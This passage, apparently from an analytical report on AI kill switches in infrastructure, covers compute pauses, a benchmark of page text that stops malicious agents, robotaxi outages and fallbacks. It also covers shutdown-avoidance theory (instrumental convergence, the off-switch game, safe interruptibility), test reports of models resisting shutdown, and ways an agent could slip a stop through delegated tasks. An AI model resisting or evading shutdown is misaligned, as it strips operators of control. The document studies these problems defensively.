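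*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) includes such licences in its proposal for a worldwide "Compute Pause Button", which would prevent anyone from training a model with more than an agreed amount of computing. Chips would enforce the limit, a global registry would record where the chips are, and export controls and production quotas would restrict who could get them. One author works for PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI development.

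The pause button is mainly meant to prevent dangerous systems from being built. A limit on training would not stop an existing model, since running it uses a separate and much smaller amount of computing at any one time. To stop an agent that is already attacking a waterworks, the authority would need a way to disable the chips running it.

The technology is also unfinished. Barnett and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and support preparing for a halt, rate controls built into chips as low in readiness, which on their scale means that no working prototypes exist. They rate controls imposed at data centres, including kill switches for chips, as high in readiness. Al Ramiah and colleagues also acknowledge that some of their mechanisms are not ready to use. Even if manufacturers added a reliable control next year, the chips they had already sold would lack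 it.

A fixed limit on training also weakens as methods improve. If the computing needed for the same result halves each year, a model that takes 10^25 calculations to train today will take about 1.25 × 10^24 in three years, an eighth as many. Al Ramiah and colleagues would let an expert panel lower the limit, using broad tests of ability to decide by how much. This would work only if countries that disagree about AI can agree on each new limit.

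Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that their measures would greatly expand international government authority over AI development and delay some of its benefits, but they argue that waiting until dangerous systems are in use would require even more intrusive controls. A licensing authority would also be an attractive target, because whoever gained control of it could disable computers around the world or keep dangerous ones running.

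### Stopping an agent from a web page

A company under attack by an AI agent may have no access to the agent's account, model or hardware, but it does control its own website, which the agent has to read in order to use. In *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, Lee, Kim and Park (2026) used a test called KILLBENCH to find out whether text on a page can make a malicious agent stop.

The researchers gave agents 550 harmful tasks, such as collecting personal data or scanning a website for weaknesses, and worded the requests to get around the models' safeguards. They also used 250 harmless tasks to check whether the stopping text would stop legitimate agents. All the tasks ran on test websites, and the text was on the second page that each agent opened.

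The tests covered four kinds of agent: an ordinary one, one told to ignore any stop message on a page, one that could also interpret images, and one whose model had lost its safety training. The first three kinds each ran on four models, including GPT-5.2 and Grok-4.3. The fourth used a modified version of an openly published Qwen model, so the original developer cannot switch it off.

The researchers compared four types of text. The table shows how often each stopped a malicious agent as soon as the agent read it, averaged over all set-ups and excluding tasks the agent had already refused. The last column shows the share of harmless tasks that agents completed, which the researchers measured only on GPT-5.2.

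| Text on the page | Malicious agents stopped at once | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | Not applicable | 78.7% |
| A direct order to stop | 46.3% | 0.8% |
| A text found by automated search | 47.1% | 22.0% |
| A legal warning | 22.6% | 1.6% |
| A computer-optimised string of characters | 3.7% | 48.4% |

The best results were much higher than these averages. On one set-up with Grok-4.3, the text found by automated search stopped 98 percent of the malicious agents that read it. But the success rate depends heavily on the model. Averaged over the four texts, it was 46 percent for GPT-5.2 and 9 percent for Gemma 4. The text found by search still stopped 39 percent of agents running on a model with its safety training removed, while the legal warning stopped almost none of them.

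The texts also stopped most legitimate work. With the direct order on the page, an agent asked to do something harmless almost never finished. The text found by automated search stopped less harmless work, probably because the researchers had selected it to make agents conclude that their task was illegitimate, whereas the direct order simply told them to stop. It still prevented nearly three quarters of the harmless work that agents would otherwise have completed.

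These figures probably overstate how well the method would work in practice, because the researchers made sure that agents saw the text. A real agent might never open the page, or might use software that leaves the text out. The researchers also tested only websites, ran each combination once, and did not measure whether a halt prevented the intended harm.

Lee and colleagues suggest putting the text only where an agent could do serious damage, such as on pages for payments, account settings or bulk downloads. A power company could put it on a login page that no legitimate agent has reason to visit. Limiting the text to such pages would reduce harm to ordinary users. However, an attacker can tell an agent in advance to ignore such messages. Against agents with those instructions, the text found by automated search worked only 16 percent of the time, and the direct order 8 percent.

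## What is lost when the AI is switched off

Stopping an AI system also stops the work it was doing. A 15-minute stop hardly matters in a stock market, because shareholders still own the same shares afterwards. But customers of a power grid keep drawing electricity while a controller is off, so something else has to match supply to demand every second. Hospital patients still need drugs and scans, and a car moving at 30 metres a second covers 300 metres in ten seconds unless something brakes it.

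The uses of AI in infrastructure can be sorted by what a stop does to them:

| Effect of a stop | Examples | What has to be ready |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing urgent | Preparing data for a grid study, drafting maintenance reports | A list of unfinished work |
| Degraded service | Forecasting electricity demand, ranking hospital scans by urgency | People or simpler software for the most urgent part |
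| Immediate danger | Steering a vehicle, holding a grid's voltage steady, adjusting a ventilator | An automatic fallback that takes over at once |

A use can move down the table if the stop lasts. A law-firm article on Mondaq about the effects of kill switches gives the example of an accountancy practice whose AI agent signs up new clients. The practice might tolerate losing the agent for a few days, but a loss of months could be disastrous. The number of systems that stop together also matters, because hundreds of stalled taxis can block a city's ambulances, while a single one is only a nuisance.

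### The robotaxis that stopped in San Francisco

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, stated in a filing to the state's utilities regulator that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. (Waymo, 2026).

Waymo's cars were not switched off during the San Francisco outage. A Waymo car treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. If the software is uncertain whether to go, the car requests confirmation from a remote employee and waits for the answer. This worked for the first few hours, and the company counted more than 7,000 dark signals that its cars crossed successfully that day, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). But at about 5 p.m. the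 cars began sending far more requests than usual, and the staff fell behind.

Waymo has about 70 remote assistants in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, according to The Voice of San Francisco. If all 70 were on duty and each request took 30 seconds, they could answer 140 requests a minute. If the cars sent 200 a minute, the queue would grow by 60 every minute, and after ten minutes a new request would have to wait more than four minutes. The real numbers are unknown, because the company declined to tell the city how many cars each remote operator covers.

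The remote staff were the cars' fallback, and they could cope as long as the cars ran into trouble at different times. The blackout caused the same problem in hundreds of cars at once. This is a common cause failure, as when a badly calibrated instrument makes all of a plant's sensors read low.

The regulator defines a stoppage as a stop of at least two minutes in which a car cannot proceed without outside help. Waymo logged 1,593 stoppages in the affected area, though it says ordinary traffic caused some of them. After more than 96 percent of them, the car eventually drove on by itself. SFCTA, the county's transport authority, reports that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. It also reports that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it appears to have counted stops as cars, since only 829 cars were in the area.

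It is less clear how long the cars blocked traffic, and the company declined to tell the city. Mass Transit's *CA* (2026), a reprinted San Francisco Chronicle article, describes text messages between Mayor Daniel Lurie and Waymo's chief executive. At 5:46 p.m. Lurie wrote that a car was keeping a fire truck from an active fire. At 8:24 p.m. the chief executive replied that all the locations had been clear since before 7 p.m., so the fire truck may have waited anywhere from two minutes to about seventy. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of a Fast Company investigation, cites an estimate by the robotics expert Missy Cummings that Waymo delays take about 20 minutes on average to resolve. That estimate appears to describe Waymo's incidents in general, not this night.

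The effects on emergency services are better documented. Stopped cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that caused the blackout. City staff called Waymo's hotline for emergency crews 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold. A city supervisor said at a hearing in March that the law requires an answer within 30 seconds.

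Waymo suspended its taxi service at about 5:55 p.m., roughly an hour after the requests began to pile up. It told the hearing that it had wanted passengers to reach their destinations, and that the power company's estimates of when power would return had been too optimistic. It had already started recalling some cars at 3 p.m. because its own buildings had lost power. If it had stopped taking new passengers then, more cars could have left the streets while they were still handling the dark traffic signals.

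Waymo has since added an alert for sudden surges in requests about dark traffic signals. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, reports that the company can also notify the whole fleet of a regional blackout, so that cars no longer have to ask for help at dark signals. The second change is better than hiring a few more remote staff because it prevents the requests that caused the queue. But it helps only if someone recognises the blackout and the message reaches the cars.

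An earthquake might take down the mobile network as well. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warns that hundreds of frozen robotaxis could then block emergency crews. Philip Koopman, a computer engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, wants regulators to demand proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake. Cummings wants the federal government to require backup remote operations.

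Later events only partly tested the changes. On July 4, 2026, Waymo cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco (Popa, 2026, *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*). A remote assistant can't help a car with an empty battery pull over. In November, the company tracked an approaching storm and reduced its fleet before pausing service (The Machine Record, *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*). One car still blocked a flooded junction. Reducing the fleet early was an improvement on December, but the flood did not test the new blackout message.

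### When stopping is not a safe state

Engineers who design driverless cars use the term "minimal risk condition" for the state a car should reach when it can't continue its trip. Bryant Walker Smith argues in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that the industry's standard for classifying automated driving needs a minimum requirement for this state. He says that if a car pauses in a live traffic lane where a human driver wouldn't, it arguably belongs in a lower class of automation, one that still relies on a person. The same test is useful for other systems, because a controller that stops and waits for help has a safe state only if the plant can safely go without it until help arrives.

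A second fleet failed this test in Wuhan, China, on March 31, 2026. At least 100 robotaxis from Apollo Go, a service of the technology company Baidu, stopped in the road, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) says the police received the first reports at 8:57 p.m. Passengers could open the doors, but some were afraid to step into heavy traffic, and local media reported that some stayed inside for nearly two hours. The police reported no injuries.

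The cause remains uncertain. 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a Chinese commentary, says that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a rule to stop where they were, and that the stopped cars led to several rear-end collisions. In September, FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) noted that Baidu had still not publicly explained the cause or described its repairs.

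If the commentary is right, the Wuhan cars lost their connection to outside help, whereas the San Francisco cars were still connected to people who were too busy. Passengers in Wuhan also had uneven success calling for help. One got through within seconds of pressing the emergency button. Another said the system kept hanging up on him and that he had to call customer service more than 20 times, according to 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026).

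A draft Chinese national standard, completed in June 2026, would require a car to handle the situation with its own equipment when communications are unstable or remote assistance fails. The same principle would suit an AI controller in a waterworks. If the controller depends on a distant data centre, the equipment that brings the pumps to a safe state should be on site.

### What a fallback needs

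When an AI system is switched off, the most dependable fallback is usually a simpler machine. Suppose a water works uses AI to vary its chlorine dose between 1 and 2 milligrams per litre, depending on the quality of the incoming water. A simple controller could always dose 2 milligrams per litre. It would waste chlorine on most days, but the water would stay safe until the AI was switched back on.

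The simple controller should run all the time, reading the sensors and calculating settings without sending them to the pumps. Staff can then compare its settings with the AI's every day. If it starts only in an emergency, they may not learn until then that someone replaced a sensor months ago and the controller can't read the new one.

Office work may need a different fallback, such as an older AI model. Mondaq recommends using older models where they are good enough, partly because authorities are less likely to disable them. But an older model from the same provider may run in the same data centre and use the same customer account, so an outage or a suspended account could make both models unavailable. The older model may also have the fault that made someone switch off the new one. A model from another company avoids some of these problems, though staff have to test it on the work it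 would take over before it is needed.

People can take over where neither machine is good enough, but they can usually do only part of the work. If AI sorts 600 scans a night at a hospital and the doctors on duty can read 200, the hospital needs another way to choose which 200 to read first. It might start with patients in intensive care and those whose doctors marked the request urgent. Managers have to agree on that order in advance, because nobody will have time to debate it once scans back up.

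In a drill to test these arrangements, staff switch the AI off at a quiet hour, run the plant with the fallback, and record how long the change took and what went wrong. If 12 operators take turns leading a monthly drill, each leads one a year, which may not be often enough for a complicated plant.

ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* reports that 79 percent of 459 security and compliance professionals surveyed said their organisation had no tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real time. The survey comes from Kiteworks, a software company with an interest in showing that customers are unprepared, and is not specific to infrastructure.

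### How manual skill fades

The better an AI system works, the less practice people get at doing its job. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. Automation takes over the routine work and leaves operators with the rare emergencies, so they need more skill than before.

Research on pilots suggests that some skills fade faster than others. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. Their instrument-scanning and manual control skills were mostly intact, even when they seldom practised. The pilots had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed.

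In a medical study published in 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced AI to help doctors spot growths. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of these examinations before the introduction and 22.4 percent afterwards. The study was observational, so differences between the patients or heavier workloads may explain part of the drop.

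Neither study concerns a power station or a waterworks, but the pilots' results suggest how operators there should train. An operator may remember how to open a valve but be slow to work out which one to open. Drills should therefore begin with confusing readings, and operators should sometimes have to diagnose a problem before they see the AI's answer.

### When everyone depends on one model

Suppose ten neighbouring water companies each use a different AI system, and each system is unavailable on 1 percent of days. The companies lend each other staff, and together they can help two companies at a time. If the systems fail independently, three or more will be down on the same day about once every 24 years. If all ten companies instead use one model with the same 1 percent failure rate, they will all lose it about once every 100 days, and none will be able to help the others.

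A company can depend on a single frontier model without knowing it, for example when it buys its maintenance software and its customer service from two suppliers that both rent that model. ITPro therefore advises companies to list the models used in their important processes and the providers behind them. It quotes a security executive who expects small firms to be more exposed, because they have less money to spend on several models.

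The usual protection against an outage can also defeat a deliberate stop. For example, cloud software can restart an agent on another server. A-Team Insight's *Why an AI ‘Kill Switch’ Is Harder Than It Sounds* points out that financial firms' backup arrangements may likewise move work to another region when a data centre is shut down.

An unwanted restart of a plant's AI could be worse than not stopping it. If a second copy of the AI starts up elsewhere and sends commands to a pump that an operator is running by hand, the AI and the operator may work against each other. Whoever stops the AI should also freeze its queue of tasks and cancel its credentials. The pump should accept commands from only one controller at a time, and a switch at the plant should determine which one.

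### Stops set off by mistake, by attackers or for political ends

A working pause or kill switch gives an attacker another way to cause harm. Someone who can't break into a waterworks might steal the password to its AI's kill switch, or fake evidence to persuade an official to use it. An attacker might sometimes be able to trigger a stop without the switch. The San Francisco cars stopped because of a fire at a substation, and arson would have had the same effect.

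Requiring two people to confirm each order would help guard against mistakes and theft, but it would also slow down a genuine stop. A good fallback avoids this trade-off. If the plant keeps running safely on its simple controller, an attacker gains little by switching off the AI, and staff can stop the AI quickly with less worry about a false alarm.

Political misuse is harder to prevent because the person giving the order has the authority to give it. After the American order against Anthropic's models in June 2026, Mondaq's article warned that the line between national security and protecting domestic industries was blurring. Running a model in a British data centre might not protect British customers, since the model's owner could still disconnect it from abroad. Britain's own export control powers might cover AI, so its allies face a similar risk on a smaller scale.

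Customers can't expect much compensation. Anthropic's standard terms allow the company to suspend the service if the law prohibits providing it, and exclude liability for the customer's losses. A large utility might negotiate better terms, but money paid months later would not help it maintain the water supply during the shutdown.

### Could a required switch cause the disaster?

Some opponents think a law requiring kill switches would do more harm than the AI it is meant to stop. The Washington Examiner opinion article *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* makes this claim in its title and dismisses the rogue-AI scenarios behind the AI Kill Switch Act as science fiction.

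A serious argument for this position is that the switch itself could cause widespread outages. The law would make each large developer maintain a way to stop its model for every customer at once. As hospitals, utilities and banks come to depend on a few models, one mistaken or malicious order could interrupt all of them, which a fault in a single hospital's software could not do. The switch would be open to misuse every day, even if a rogue AI never appeared. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio makes a milder version of this case in ITPro, warning that officials could cause economic harm if they use a switch too aggressively or without clear standards.

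One reply is that the danger already exists, because developers can withdraw their models today, as Anthropic did in June. A planned stop is also better than an improvised one, as the Brady report argued about trading halts. This is a good reason to have rules about who may use a switch and when, but a weaker reason to require new switches that act faster or more broadly than existing ones.

Supporters also point out that a stop need not be total. In TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, the lawyer Nikki Bhargava describes the American bill as calling for a graduated response, in which developers might slow a system down and would shut it off only if the risk was catastrophic. Throttling would spare most customers, but the bill does not guarantee throttling or a backup.

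The opponents' argument is therefore strongest against an order that withdraws a whole model from customers who have no fallback, and has little force against suspending a single account. Lawmakers could address much of this concern by requiring a tested fallback wherever stopping a model could endanger people. Infrastructure companies need a fallback anyway, because a model can also fail by accident.

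### When false trips are worth their cost

A stop is worth making when the damage it is likely to prevent exceeds its own cost:

*chance that the alarm is genuine × damage prevented > cost of the stop*

Suppose a monitor on a water company's AI controller raises 20 alarms a year, and one is genuine. If nobody stops the AI that time, the damage will be $10 million. With a good fallback, each stop costs $50,000 in overtime and wasted chemicals. Without one, each stop interrupts the water supply and costs $2 million.

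| Policy | Expected cost a year |
|---|---|
| Ignore every alarm | 1 × $10 million = $10 million |
| Stop at every alarm, with a fallback | 20 × $50,000 = $1 million |
| Stop at every alarm, without a fallback | 20 × $2 million = $40 million |

With the fallback, the company should stop the AI at every alarm, even though 19 out of 20 are false, because stopping is worthwhile if at least 1 alarm in 200 is genuine. Without the fallback, at least 1 in 5 would have to be genuine, so the company would do better to ignore this monitor and accept the $10 million loss. The fallback therefore saves $9 million a year before maintenance costs, with no change in the monitor's accuracy.

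The calculation assumes that a stop always prevents the damage. If the stop comes too late half the time, it prevents an average of $5 million in damage, and at least 1 alarm in 100 has to be genuine for stopping to be worth the cost, even with the fallback. The company would also have to decide how to count injuries and deaths, which the dollar figures leave out.

The result also depends on whose losses the decision-maker counts. Waymo earned fares by keeping its service running on the afternoon of the blackout, while the city's emergency crews had to deal with cars blocking their way. A company that counts only its own losses will tend to stop too late in such a case, and an official who doesn't bear the losses from an interruption may order too many stops.

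## Systems that have a reason to avoid being stopped

Perez argues that AI agents differ from escalators, process plants and railways because a sufficiently capable agent may work around a stop or resist it. A boiler behaves the same whether or not it has a shutdown valve. Traders may sell early if they expect a halt, but they cannot switch off the market's circuit breaker. The attackers who got into a petrochemical plant's safety system in 2017 could have disabled it, but the threat came from people rather than from the plant itself.

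An agent could try to avoid being stopped without having a survival instinct or feelings. When researchers write that an agent "wants" or "prefers" something, they usually mean only that it acts as if it did, as a chess program acts as if it wanted to win.

### Why staying on helps with almost any goal

Suppose an agent's task is to fill a reservoir by midnight, and it learns that an operator plans to switch it off at 8 p.m. If the agent expects to fill the reservoir more reliably than whatever replaces it, it has a reason to prevent the shutdown, even though nobody gave it the goal of staying on. The same is true of an agent that trades shares or fetches coffee. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Researchers call this argument instrumental convergence, because very different final goals lead to the same intermediate goals, such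 as staying on.

An agent can act on a reason to avoid being stopped only if it knows that people can switch it off and is able to interfere. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) gives the example of MuZero, a DeepMind game-playing program that meets neither condition, so whether it shuts down depends only on what people want. The same is probably true of most small predictive models in plant controllers. An office agent with a command line and access to documents about its own set-up may meet both conditions.

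*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) points out that an agent may have several goals. If the reservoir agent also gives enough weight to following its operators' wishes, it does better by shutting down when they ask. The argument therefore needs assumptions about which goals an agent has and how it weighs them, and Thorstad thinks the argument's supporters have not defended these assumptions well enough.

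Alexander Turner and colleagues have tried to fill this gap with mathematics. They showed that, under certain conditions, avoiding shutdown is the best course for most of the goals an agent could have. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that this tells us little about how a particular agent will behave. Very few of the possible ways to arrange a library's books are alphabetical, but a librarian can still put them in alphabetical order. Training may likewise produce one of the less common goals, for which avoiding shutdown is not the best course. Neither the theorem nor the objection establishes whether training reliably produces the right goals.

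Recent models have sometimes ignored or interfered with a shutdown in tests, but *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) found low overall rates. It also cautions that a model's stated reasons do not establish its motives. Thorstad adds that a leading earlier study involved no significant harm, and that clearer instructions eliminated the resistance in follow-up work with three models.

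Thorstad mainly disputes the claim that such behaviour could lead to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something comparably bad. He accepts that some systems resist shutdown in some situations. That is enough to justify precautions at a waterworks, where an agent that kept working for ten minutes after an order to stop could do serious damage even if it had no general aim of staying alive.

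### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a machine would have a reason to let a human switch it off. In the game, a robot aims to benefit a human but is unsure whether a particular action would. It can act at once, bypassing the human; propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off; or switch itself off, which is worth 0.

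Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is then worth, on average:

*0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2*

A faultless human allows the action only if it is good, so waiting is worth:

*0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6*

The robot does best by waiting, because the human has information the robot lacks. If she switches it off, the action would have been harmful, so a robot that aims to benefit her loses nothing by being stopped.

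Now suppose that the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.05. Acting at once is worth 8.5, and waiting for a faultless human is worth 9.5. But real people make mistakes. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth:

*0.95 × 10 × (1 − e) + 0.05 × (−20) × e = 9.5 − 10.5e*

This is more than 8.5 only if *e* is below about 9.5 percent. If the robot expects the human to err more often than that, it estimates that bypassing her is better. The table repeats the calculation for other probabilities. In the first row, the robot's best alternative to waiting is to switch itself off.

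| Chance that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a faultless human | Waiting is best if the human errs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 43% of the time |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% of the time |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% of the time |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | Waiting is never better |

The more certain a robot is about what a human wants, the more reliable the human has to be for the robot to have reason to defer. Sometimes the robot should not defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not give the child an off switch.

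The danger is that an overconfident robot will act when it should wait for the human. Suppose it estimates a 99 percent chance that the action is good, the true chance is 60 percent, and the human errs 5 percent of the time. The robot acts at once and causes an average loss of 2, whereas waiting would have brought an average gain of 5.3.

Designers can't solve this by making the robot uncertain about everything. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot that is more uncertain than the evidence justifies does less useful work, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. They recommend that designers represent the real uncertainty as accurately as possible.

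The game also gives plants a reason to make their operators' work easier. If an operator has to approve 300 proposals a night and starts approving them without checking, her error rate rises, and a machine of this kind has less reason to wait for her decision. Fewer proposals and clearer displays would improve her decisions and give the machine more reason to defer to them.

### What the game leaves out

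In the original game, the robot can learn what the human wants only from her decision. The researchers acknowledge that a robot with another source of information might disable the switch, use that source to find out whether the action is good, and then decide for itself. The game also covers only one decision. A robot that keeps learning about the human's wishes will become less uncertain about them, so it will have less reason to wait, as the table shows. This would be harmless if the robot had learned her wishes correctly, but the switch is meant for cases where it has learned them incorrectly.

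*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the original result without overturning it. The paper calls the original assumptions about the robot's beliefs and the human's errors typically unrealistic. It works out what the robot would do under any pattern of belief and error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics.

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) considers a human and a machine that each know things the other doesn't. Giving them more information can then make the machine defer to the human either more or less. For example, a controller might have a sensor reading showing that an alarming valve movement is safe, but the operator can't see it. If she would stop the movement, a controller that aims to help her may do better by acting without asking her first.

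A more basic difficulty is that the game assumes the robot aims to benefit the human. A robot that was certain of a different aim would have no reason to treat the human's decision as useful information. The game shows how doubt about what the human wants could make a machine accept being stopped, but not how to give a current language model that doubt or check that the model has it.

### Learning rules that ignore interruptions

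An agent may also learn to avoid being stopped without planning ahead. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and whenever it rains while the robot is outside, a person shuts the robot down and carries it in, so it earns nothing.

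If the two jobs take equally long, going outside earns an average reward of 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors. Its owner wanted the boxes from outside and meant only to protect the robot from the rain. Another robot might learn to disable the button to get more reward.

Whether this happens depends on how the robot learns. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard methods that keep an estimate of what each action is worth in each situation. After the robot goes outside, it updates its estimate of what going outside is worth:

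- Q-learning uses the value of the *best* next action, even if the robot did something else. Carrying a box is worth 1, so the estimate tends towards 1 however often someone interrupts the robot.
- Sarsa uses the value of the action that the robot *actually took* next. Half the time that was a forced stop worth 0, so the estimate tends towards 0.5, less than the 0.6 for sorting.

This works because Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary takeover of the robot's actions rather than as an event in its surroundings. Q-learning can then ignore the forced action. Sarsa needs a small change to do the same. When someone interrupts the robot, the modified method updates its estimate with an action the robot would have chosen by itself. Deleting interrupted runs from the training data is not a safe substitute, because it can introduce its own bias. If people mostly step in just before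 an accident, deleting those runs would make dangerous behaviour look harmless.

The proof requires the robot to sometimes ignore the button while it is learning, because constant interruptions could keep it from exploring. Under one schedule that meets this requirement, the robot ignores 10 percent of button presses in a situation it has met 100 times, and 1 percent in one it has met 10,000 times. That may be acceptable in a simulator, but a chemical plant needs a stop button that works the first time it is pressed.

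Orseau and Armstrong left open whether every learning method can be made safe in this way, and named policy search as an uncertain case. Policy search adjusts an agent's behaviour directly instead of first estimating the value of each action. Developers commonly use this type of method to train language models with reinforcement learning, so the result for Q-learning does not automatically apply to today's agents.

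Planned stops raise a different problem. Operators who shut down an agent at 2 a.m. every night want it to prepare by finishing its tasks or handing them over. An agent that acts as if it will never be interrupted would not do this, and Orseau and Armstrong suggest that planned stops may need a completely different solution.

### What Thornley proves

Thornley defines the shutdown problem as designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Each requirement is easy to meet on its own. For example, an agent that does nothing will never tamper with its button, but it is not useful.

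He proves three theorems about why the combination is hard. The first concerns an agent that thinks at least one step ahead, prefers a higher chance of a better outcome, and has no objection to tampering as such. Given a few further conditions, such an agent will try to prevent the shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers the outcome in which it keeps running, and will try to cause a press if it prefers the outcome in which it shuts down.

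The second theorem shows why it is difficult for designers to make the agent indifferent to the button. Suppose an agent's job is to discover facts, and it can find between 0 and 5 of them in either a short run or a long one. To be useful, it should prefer more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. If it is indifferent between 3 facts in a short run and 3 in a long run, it must prefer 4 facts in a long run to 3 in a short one, and will try to stay on. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one, and the agent can be indifferent in at most 6 of them. In the other 30 or more, it prefers either the short run or the long one.

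According to the third theorem, the more patient an agent is, the more it will give up now to control its shutdown button later. An agent that finds 5 facts an hour might spend an hour blocking the button so that it can run for 10 more hours. It would give up 5 facts and gain 50. An agent that counted only the next hour would have no reason to do this, but it would also be useless for any task that takes planning.

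Thornley uses the theorems to look for a condition that designers could safely break. One option is to train agents to dislike tampering with the shutdown button. He doubts anyone could be confident that this dislike was strong and general enough, because tampering can take many forms and researchers have a limited understanding of what goes on inside trained models.

He sees more promise in dropping completeness. An agent with complete preferences either prefers one of two outcomes or is exactly indifferent between them, and if it is indifferent, any small improvement to one makes it prefer that one. People often lack such preferences. Someone torn between becoming a doctor and becoming a musician will usually still be torn if the hospital offers one more dollar a year. An agent that compared short and long runs in this way could prefer 4 facts to 3 in runs of equal length without having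 a reason to change how long it runs.

### A proposed solution and its cost

Carissa Cullen, Thornley and others have since trained agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length and to choose at random between runs of different lengths. Thorstad reports that in simple grid worlds, the agents learned to do this almost perfectly and still collected nearly as many rewards as possible at each length.

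He objects that a longer run is often better for good reasons. If an agent can find 5 facts in a short run or 50 in a long one, choosing each half the time yields an average of 27.5, while an ordinary agent would choose the long run and find 50. This loss may be smaller in a plant, because the operator rather than the agent should decide how long the system runs. But that decision is not always easy to separate from the agent's other decisions. A maintenance robot that recharges its battery also extends its run, and nobody wants it to choose at random whether to recharge.

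Thorstad also questions whether the first theorem describes the case that matters. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when he asks. Similarly, an agent may prefer to keep running until someone asks it to stop. The request is evidence that continuing would cause harm, and an agent that cares about people's wishes has a further reason to comply. Thornley's doubts about training partly answer this, since designers would have to make sure that the agent cares enough. Thorstad replies that an agent can fall well short of perfect obedience and still heed an emphatic warning of catastrophe. That is plausible, but an operator also needs the agent to comply with routine requests to stop.

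*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines incomplete preferences with the off-switch game's uncertainty. It treats shutdown as part of a game in which the machine tries to satisfy human preferences, and requires the machine's preferences about outcomes and about shutdown to be independent of each other.

### Keeping the switch out of reach

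All these proposals try to give the agent a reason to accept a stop, or at least to remove any reason to resist one. An operator who buys an AI system cannot reliably check whether any of them has worked. The stop should therefore not depend on the agent's preferences, just as a plant's shutdown system does not depend on its ordinary controls.

An agent's credentials must not let it change its kill switch or the accounts of the people who can stop it. Operators can still ask the agent to stop first, so that it can leave its work in good order. If it hasn't finished after, say, 60 seconds, a separate device should cut off its access without waiting for a reply. In an emergency, operators can skip the request.

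Asking a system to stop also has a security weakness. Biyani and colleagues found that some models stop for a fake request when they can't check where it came from. An agent should therefore be able to verify a request to stop, but a forced stop should not depend on that check.

A stop has to reach any work that an agent has passed to other agents, as well as the tasks and programs it leaves running. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that a program could be set to start a task when it stops receiving a regular signal from the agent, so that stopping the agent triggers the task. The paper recommends keeping records of all delegated work and the permissions it uses, and protecting those records and the shutdown controls from the agents. Even with these measures, a stop can reach only what the operator still controls, so it can't reach a copy running on somebody else's hardware.

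The operator has to test the switch. A model may recognise a test and behave differently, so the operator should make some stops unannounced during normal work, when the fallback is ready. Staff should confirm each stop from network records and equipment readings, not from the agent's own report. They should repeat the test whenever the developer changes the model or someone gives the agent a new tool, because either change could give it a way around a switch that worked before.

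## How long a pause lasts and how operation resumes

A stock market can reopen after a 15-minute pause because the wait gives buyers time to return. Waiting does not fix a faulty AI model, because its weights stay the same and it will probably make the same mistake in the same situation.

Some AI pauses can end after a set time. For example, if a robotaxi company's remote staff have fallen behind, the company can hold new trips long enough for them to clear the queue. But if the fault is in the model or its safeguards, operation should resume only when a specified condition is met.

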